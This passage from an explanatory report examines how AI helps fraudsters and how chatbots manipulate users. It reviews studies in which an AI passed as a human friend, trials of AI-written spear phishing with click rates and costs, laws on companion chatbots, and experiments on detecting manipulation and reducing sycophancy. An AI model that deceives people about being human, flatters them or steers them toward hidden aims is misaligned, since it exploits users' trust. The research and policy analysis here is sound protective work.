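In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% (roughly 260 people) worked on the first two stages, making contact and building trust. The paper's abstract applies this figure to scam labour in general, but other groups may organise their work differently.

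Like Martin with Ruth, the workers know nothing about the target at first and learn by asking. But they also choose their victims, which can make their methods seem more powerful than they are. Suppose a team writes to 10,000 people, 20 are still talking after a month, and five of those send money. The team has succeeded with a quarter of the people it befriended, but with only one in 2,000 of those it approached.

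The victim's feeling of being understood doesn't fully explain the last stage either. Friendship may explain why the victim tried the website, but being able to withdraw $200 looks like good evidence that the site is genuine, which helps explain why a cautious person might then send much more.

### A week of messages from a person and an AI

Gressel's team also compared an AI with human partners in the trust-building stage. The team told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was actually an AI that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and sent short, informal messages after realistic delays. Both partners followed a similar plan for winning trust, which did not involve romance. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app.

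The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner on a combined score from three questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not statistically significant for how reliable the partner seemed. About 46% of volunteers installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% for the human.

With 22 volunteers, these percentages represent roughly ten and four people. Everyone received both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. The gap would be statistically significant in an exact test only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's. The apps also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partner recommended a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have had more use for the AI's.

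The human partners were university employees with six hours of training who took part during their normal work. They lacked the experience of professional fraudsters and workers' fear of punishment. The volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, which was always ready to continue. Its advantage over the busy employees may have come as much from its availability as from anything it said. Another ten volunteers enrolled but dropped out, so those who remained may have been unusually fond of messaging.

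The study still shows that an AI could pass as a friend for a week with people who weren't expecting an AI. One volunteer called it "a very good listener" that "made me feel heard and understood". When it forgot somebody's name or introduced itself a second time, people accepted an excuse about being forgetful and still felt that it understood them. Several people briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all dismissed the idea. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 people picked the right one, so they had probably noticed clues earlier but had no reason to act on them.

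A larger study, with 492 participants across two experiments, supports the finding about trust. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports that students felt closer to an AI than to a human when the questions were personal and they believed both partners were human. The researchers had collected all the partners' answers in advance, so no partner, human or AI, had read anything the participants wrote. People can therefore come to feel close to someone who knows nothing about them. But the experiments measured closeness, which is very different from willingness to send a stranger money.

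Gressel and colleagues also found that commercial safety filters don't reliably recognise romance-baiting, because most of the messages are friendly. The warning signs are in how the relationship develops: a new online friend becomes close quickly, never meets in person, and claims to know a lot about investing.

### What tailoring adds to a phishing email

Phishers pose as a trustworthy sender to get people to click on a link, reveal a password or pay money. In spear phishing, they tailor the message to one recipient. Researching each target used to take a person time, but AI can now do most of it.

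*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, asked 180 US workers to rate simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o wrote from details they supplied. The most general emails mentioned only the person's workplace. Others added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague and a shared project. With each added level of detail, workers rated the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and the odds of their saying they would open the link rose by 28%. If 10% of people said they would open the link in the most general email, about 19% would say so for the most detailed one.

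The participants knew the emails were fake, so these figures don't predict how often people would click at work. Their explanations are more informative. They found an email more believable when its details matched their job, and became suspicious when details were wrong or vague. Accurate knowledge of the target seems to matter more in these emails than in a long friendship, because a worker can check an email against what she knows about her job and the sender has no chance to apologise for a mistake.

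In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) measured real clicks by sending emails to 7,741 staff as part of a German university's security training. The university had warned the staff to expect a phishing exercise. For the tailored emails, an AI searched the web for each person's address, wrote a profile and composed a message. One researcher also wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, taking seven minutes for each.

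| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored, written by a person | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Tailored, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |

The researchers give 10.0% for the tailored AI emails because they divided by the number sent instead of the number delivered. They conclude that tailoring nearly tripled the click rate. But most people who received generic emails had no public information online, and they may have differed in other ways, for example by using their university accounts less. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

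| Public information about the recipient | Tailored AI email | Generic AI email | Generic human email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Some | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

On average, about 6% of these people clicked on a generic email, so tailoring nearly doubled the rate. This estimate is rough because each figure for generic emails comes from at most 100 people. Some of the difference may also come from the emails' topics, since the tailored ones were often about conferences or collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey.

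People who had the most information about them online clicked least on tailored emails. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI wrote vaguer emails, with fewer concrete details, when it had a long profile. Knowing more about a target doesn't help if the writer, human or AI, picks the wrong details. The person who wrote emails by hand did much better than the AI with the same kind of information, but the AI tools were small models that could run on the researchers' own computers. Stronger models would probably narrow the gap.

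An older trial found no gap between AI and human experts at phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report that 54% of people clicked on emails from human experts, 54% on fully automated ones and 56% on AI emails that a person had helped with. Only 12% clicked on ordinary phishing emails. The AI's profiles of the targets were accurate in 88% of cases. But the trial had only 101 participants, about 25 in each of the four groups, so the true rate for automated emails could easily be 35% or 70%. This is too imprecise to establish that AI is as good as an expert. The ordinary emails may also have been worse for reasons unrelated to tailoring.

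Click rates vary too much between studies for any one of them to serve as a general figure. They also measure only the first step of an attack, since someone may open a link but then become suspicious and enter no information.

### What volume adds

An attacker cares about the total number of victims as well as the success rate. At the German university, the AI produced 4,010 tailored emails in about 50 hours on a single graphics processor, for roughly $120. In the same time, a person spending seven minutes on each email would write about 430. At the click rates in the experiment, the AI would get about 400 clicks and the person about 100, even though each AI email was less than half as likely to get a click.

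Attackers can partly make up for not tailoring emails by sending more of them. If 10% of people click on a tailored email and 6% on a generic one, sending the generic email to 1,700 people brings about as many clicks as sending tailored ones to 1,000. A criminal with millions of addresses may therefore gain little from tailoring. Tailoring matters more to someone who wants to break into one particular company and can write only to its 500 employees.

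*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), the first report of Heiding's trial, estimates that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. The estimated gain comes from reaching more people at a lower cost. In the trial, the AI's emails were no more persuasive than an expert's.

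The same reasoning applies to romance-baiting. An AI slightly worse than a human at building trust could still do more harm if it could talk to thousands of people at once.

### How criminals use AI, and what can't be attributed to it

Gressel and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence of actual use, having asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 into 2025. All of them said that ChatGPT was part of daily work. Workers used it to improve their writing, translate messages and draft replies based on what the victim had said earlier. Some groups were also testing whether one worker could use AI to hold several conversations at once. For the occasional video call, workers could use face-swapping software.

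With AI's help, a worker who speaks no Spanish can send an attentive reply to a victim in Madrid, and a worker who has stopped paying attention can still refer to the victim's sister by name. The victim is responding partly to the AI's use of accurate information and partly to the person who directs the conversation.

None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end, or one in which it did all the work of building trust. They said forced labour was still cheaper. The researchers expect full automation as AI becomes cheaper and police raid more compounds. That is plausible, and the relative costs may already have changed since the interviews ended in 2025. The researchers found insiders through charities, survivors and other contacts, so the interviews can't show how common AI is across the industry. They also can't show how much extra money it brings in.

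Crime statistics don't fill this gap. Francia and colleagues cite Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which describes AI-supported activity as a growing influence on breaches, and attacks on people as a continuing major concern. They also cite FBI figures in which phishing and related impersonation make up a large share of complaints. The FBI reports the highest median losses for business email compromise, in which criminals often pose as an executive or a supplier to obtain payments. Someone who reports a fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Good spelling is no longer a sign that a message is genuine, and it doesn't prove that AI wrote it, since many fraudsters write well.

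An industry group counted just over a million phishing attacks in the first three months of 2025, but that total doesn't show how much AI contributed either, because criminals were sending phishing emails in bulk long before language models existed. Francia and colleagues add that organisations count different things, such as complaints or confirmed breaches, so their reports can't show whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

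Czybik and colleagues quote a security company's finding that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of breaches. These figures don't isolate the effect of tailoring, because attackers probably save tailored emails for valuable targets and put more effort into the rest of the attack. If tailoring alone explained the difference, it would make emails hundreds of times more effective, far more than in any of the experiments.

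The losses from romance-baiting are also hard to attribute to AI. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. The insiders said that language models became their main writing tool only in 2024. Much of that money therefore came from scams that people ran without them.

Investigators who seize a scam compound's records could compare how many targets stayed in contact, and how much they paid, before and after each team began to use AI. If teams adopted it at different times, investigators could use the results of teams that hadn't yet adopted it to estimate how much of the change had another cause, such as a more convincing investment website.

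## Rules, tests and defences against AI manipulation

Fraud is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes the messages. Companion apps and general chatbots are harder to regulate because most of what they do is lawful and many people enjoy using them. The EU, several US states and China have passed laws that limit manipulation or emotional dependence. Researchers have also tested ways to help people resist manipulation.

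### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that nobody may offer or use in the EU. Two of the bans, which have applied since February 2025, concern manipulation. For the first, Article 5(1)(a), to apply, four things must be true together:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
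3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision.

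The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They aren't binding (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. In the Commission's view, a system can manipulate people without anyone intending it, for example because training on human ratings rewarded manipulative answers. The ban can also apply when people notice the influence but can't resist it. Susser and colleagues, who think manipulation must be intentional and hidden, would reject both points. However, the Commission doesn't consider manipulation purposeful if it is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

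The guidelines also exclude loneliness and personal grievances from the vulnerabilities covered by Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can experience them and they aren't specific to a social or economic situation. Exploiting them may still breach Article 5(1)(a). A chatbot that used Ruth's resentment of her manager against her would therefore breach that article only if it met all four conditions above.

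### A chatbot that begs its user to stay

A companion chatbot sold in the EU that answers every goodbye with "Please don't go. I'll be so lonely" would meet the first condition. It would probably meet the second as well, because the message plays on the user's guilt, and its maker couldn't escape the ban just by showing that the behaviour came from training.

The third condition is harder to meet. A user who sends five more messages has done something she wouldn't otherwise have done, but the Commission requires a substantial effect on her choices, and she can still close the app. Five more messages are also not a significant harm. The answer could change if the pleading kept many people awake night after night, since the Commission considers how severe and lasting a harm is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

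A regulator can act before anyone is harmed if it has evidence that harm is likely. But De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on goodbyes measured extra messages, not harms such as lost sleep or neglected friends. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

The guidelines describe one companion app that the ban covers and one that it doesn't. The first makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with a risk of suicide. The second uses a human-like design to hold people's attention but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The same plea could therefore be legal or illegal, depending on the app.

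The case against the app would be stronger if its users were children. The Commission's examples of exploiting children include a human-like system that encourages unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they use it. For adults, EU consumer law might be easier to use because it does not require significant harm. But it mainly concerns commercial decisions, so it applies more clearly to a plea to renew a subscription than to a plea to keep talking.

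### Enforcement in Europe

Companies that breach Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans for most systems, but the Commission's AI Office oversees systems that a company builds on its own model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office would therefore oversee ChatGPT, while a national authority would usually oversee a small companion app that runs on another company's model.

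The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some covered the safety and security of advanced models, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered their training data and copyright. None concerned the manipulation ban. Italy's regulator fined the maker of Replika €5 million under data protection law in 2025, which is Europe's best-known penalty against a companion app.

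In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December, the day the bans began to apply, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps.

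The new bans don't cover manipulation, but a similar test could be used for it. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider can breach the bans if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates the banned images and lacks adequate safeguards. Regulators don't have to prove that a particular image caused significant harm. A similar test for manipulation would let them examine a company's precautions instead of waiting for evidence about its users' health. It would be harder to apply, though, because manipulative sentences are much harder to recognise than nude images.

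### Companion chatbots in the United States and China

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours during a long one, that they aren't talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, it was the first such law with protections designed for minors, and it lets injured people sue.

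On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed the California Legislature's *SB 1119* (2026), a much stricter law for children. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his suicide. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the default settings for under-18s limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, turn off notifications and, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over, stop the chatbot from remembering past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings.

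Adam's Law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming a "special or unique understanding" of a child because of their supposed relationship, according to FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*. The same duty applies to praise or flattery that is excessive for the context. A chatbot could presumably still tell a teenager that an argument with her mother sounded upsetting, but it shouldn't tell her that, after all their talks, it understands her in a way her mother never will.

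Nobody can yet judge how well the law works, because its main duties start on 1 July 2027. Prosecutors will be able to seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* says children can sue only if they suffer actual harm, which for emotional harm means "serious emotional distress". The law doesn't define that phrase.

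China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026 and protect adults as well as children. EFE's *China endurece la regulación de servicios de IA* reports that the rules bar services from flattering users excessively, encouraging emotional dependence that damages real relationships, or emotionally manipulating people into unreasonable decisions. Providers can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives. They must also send users a reminder after two hours of continuous use and display a pop-up when someone shows signs of dependence, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026).

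A chatbot that pleads with users to stay would face more legal trouble in China than in Europe. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, a Turkish newspaper report based on Bloomberg's coverage, mentions a Chinese ban on designs that make it hard to end a conversation. It lists fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000) when users suffer serious harm. Regulators can also stop a service from registering new users or shut it down, which would worry a large company much more than the fines.

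| Law | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of flattery and dependence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | In force | Covered only if significant harm is likely |
| New York's companion law | In force | No direct rule, but regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human |
| California, SB 243 | In force | No general rule |
| California, Adam's Law | Signed, main duties from July 2027 | Limits both for under-18s |
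| China's interim measures | In force | Prohibit both for all ages |

ByteDance and Alibaba responded to the Chinese rules before they took effect, announcing in early July that they would close the custom agents in their Doubao and Qwen apps. Users could adjust these agents' tasks and skills as well as their conversational style, so the companies may have withdrawn harmless tools along with artificial companions.

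Rules about what a chatbot may say don't determine what happens to what people tell it. On 24 November 2026, California's attorney general joined a coalition of 42 attorneys general opposing Character.AI's plan to sell its platform. The sale would include private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The auction was set for 1 December, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). A buyer could learn a great deal about people who thought they were confiding in a companion. In China, providers can't share such conversations with third parties without the user's explicit consent unless the law requires it, according to Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*.

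### What developers promise

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four large-scale risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code's definition covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so it fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that pressures one lonely user to keep talking.

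In September 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. The manipulation threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and the Model Spec, which tells its models not to flatter people.

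Anthropic's constitution for Claude deals most directly with everyday conversation. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Operators can restrict what Claude talks about, but they can't direct it to manipulate users against their own interests.

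These documents cover different things, so a company can keep one kind of promise without making another. Gemini 3 Pro readily argued for harmful positions in FAR.AI's tests, but this doesn't show that Google broke its framework, which concerns exceptional ability rather than willingness. Similarly, a company whose model gets a low manipulation score in a safety test may still design its products to keep people talking.

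Outsiders can check what chatbots say. *KI-Chatbots* (Nicolaus, 2026) describes a test by the federation of German consumer organisations, published in November. ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI told a supposed 13-year-old that they felt sad or happy, and Meta AI described sharing a meal with the user in the kitchen. But outsiders usually can't see an operator's system prompt or learn whether a company's training rewards longer conversations. These details would best reveal the company's aims, but outsiders have to rely on what the company tells them.

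Developers sometimes support regulation. Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* reports that OpenAI backed Adam's Law. OpenAI also places anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a version of ChatGPT with protections the user can't turn off. Researchers could test those protections by posing as teenagers, but they would need data from OpenAI to learn how often it misjudges people's ages.

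### Labels, warnings and training

Most of these laws require chatbots to identify themselves as AI. This protects people from one kind of deception, but it may do little to reduce a chatbot's influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The researchers told one group that an AI had written the message, told another that a human expert had, and told a third nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with flattering advice.

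Training people to recognise tactics seems more promising. Inoculation, for example, exposes people to a weakened form of an argument or trick and explains how to answer it. In a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, inoculation and advance warnings increased resistance to persuasion by about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prepared person would resist better than about 65% of unprepared people. These experiments mostly tested fixed messages, whereas a chatbot can change tactics when one fails.

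Knowing about an adviser's bias doesn't always protect people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people who learned of the bias gave the advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. So the team built a tool, DISARM, that explains manipulation during the conversation.

### The DISARM experiment

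Smith and colleagues asked 488 American adults to seek advice from a chatbot, run on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, that had a harmful hidden aim. For example, if someone asked about managing money, the chatbot would try to steer them towards risky decisions. Participants sent seven to ten messages and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers randomly assigned 238 of them to use DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial introduced the tool. A small tag then appeared under each manipulative reply, labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. People could click the tag to see the phrase, the tactic, how it might be affecting them and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics across the conversation.

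| | Without DISARM (250 people) | With DISARM (238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the chatbot's aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Agreement that its intentions were good (1–7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Rating of its advice as biased (1–7) | 4.3 | 5.6 |

DISARM reduced the movement by 12 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 16), or 78%. This is a large effect for a warning, and the most direct evidence that people can keep using a manipulative chatbot without adopting the beliefs it promotes.

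The chatbot may have been easier to resist than a fraudster's would be, because the researchers had told it to back off when someone resisted. A warning that prompted one sceptical reply could therefore also have reduced the pressure that followed. Having just learned that the chatbot was manipulative, participants may also have reported less change to avoid seeming gullible.

People rarely confronted the chatbot, even when they could see the tags. They carried on without resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. They more often disputed what it said or asked for something more specific. Those who resisted less tended to move further towards its aim, but the researchers didn't assign people to resist, so the link may reflect how sceptical participants already were.

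The control group had no warning, so the experiment can't show whether the detailed explanations helped or whether the first notice alone would have been enough. The experiment also had no honest chatbot. People who are told that a chatbot manipulates them may reject good advice as well as bad, so a fair test would include both honest and manipulative chatbots.

The greatest obstacle to using DISARM outside the laboratory is that it relied on tags from the chatbot's own plan, which named the tactic the chatbot was about to use. It didn't detect manipulation from the conversation itself. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either.

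Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if manipulation were rare. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were manipulative, a detector that caught 80% of those but also flagged 10% of the ordinary ones would flag 80 manipulative conversations and 990 innocent ones. Only about 7% of its warnings would be right, so users would soon learn to ignore them.

### Making chatbots less sycophantic

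Developers can also try to train flattery out of the model. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained Google models on artificial examples in which the truth of a claim had nothing to do with the user's opinion of it. The models became less likely to repeat a user's views and performed about as well as before on standard tests. These models are now old, and the result may not extend to more complex forms of flattery, such as taking someone's side in a family quarrel.

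Other methods have clearer drawbacks. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that was associated with sycophancy. Suppressing this pattern while the model answered made it less sycophantic but also lowered its scores on a test of general knowledge. Adding the pattern during training on data that would normally make a model sycophantic worked better. Because the pattern was already present, the model learned less of it from the data, and it kept more of its other abilities once the researchers removed the pattern.

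A model can also become too disagreeable. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are right about something and 100 are wrong. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with 95% of the users who are right and 60% of those who are wrong, so it contradicts 45 people who are right and agrees with 60 who are wrong, making 105 mistakes in total. After retraining, it agrees with 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. It now agrees with only 20 people who are wrong but contradicts 180 who are right, making 200 mistakes in total. If a test counted only agreement with mistaken users, the retraining would look like a success.

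People tend to like flattering chatbots, so a developer that removes flattery could lose customers to one that keeps it. This is an argument for rules that apply to every company.

### Tactics, outcomes or incentives

Regulators can prohibit particular tactics, penalise harmful outcomes or change the business incentives that make manipulation profitable. Rules about tactics let a regulator test a chatbot before anyone gets hurt. But many tactics have good uses. A therapist shows warmth and challenges how a patient sees himself, a language course praises learners to keep them practising, and an advertisement for a cruise may appeal to people who want company. Critics fear that broad bans would prohibit all of these.

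The Commission says that lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and lets people judge for themselves. The AI Act's preamble also protects legitimate medical treatment and states that ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself. A language-learning app could even use subliminal techniques if learners knew about them and freely agreed.

This reply works for the EU largely because its bans require significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The article names subliminal techniques, but the chatbot falls outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Without the harm requirement, the law would have to separate good influence from bad by method alone, which the philosophers haven't managed to do.

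Adam's Law has that problem. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, asks what counts as excessive praise and how much understanding is "special or unique", and argues that companies will suppress lawful speech to stay safe. Defenders can answer that the law concerns only children, takes the context of praise into account and requires only reasonable measures. FIRE still has a point about incentives, because a company that can be penalised for too much praise but not for too little may make its chatbot colder than a good teacher would be. Business groups also objected that the bill was burdensome, especially for start-ups, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

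Rules about outcomes avoid most of these difficulties, but they often apply too late. Loneliness and dependence develop slowly and have many causes, so a user who has lost touch with her friends would struggle to prove that a chatbot was responsible. Outcome rules also don't cover manipulation that does no lasting damage, though many philosophers would say it still wrongs the person manipulated.

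In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, the hidden aim mattered far more than the added tactics, which is a reason to pay more attention to aims. A ban on tactics wouldn't stop a polite shopping assistant from recommending whichever phone earns the highest commission. A duty to disclose the commission might help. The reform of police interviewing in England similarly changed the purpose of the interview as well as the tactics.

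Incentives are difficult to regulate because subscriptions and advertising both reward a company for keeping users, whether it does so by being useful or by manipulating them. Banning either business model would therefore be a crude remedy. A more precise rule would forbid companies to train chatbots to prolong conversations for their own sake, but a regulator could enforce it only with access to the training records.

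A sensible approach would be to ban the few tactics that have little legitimate use, such as a chatbot claiming to be human or obstructing someone who wants to leave, and to reserve the largest fines for serious harm. Inspectors could look for incentives to manipulate users. Adam's Law already requires independent child-safety audits, and an auditor with access to a company's training process might find out whether its chatbot earns a higher score when a child stays up to keep chatting.
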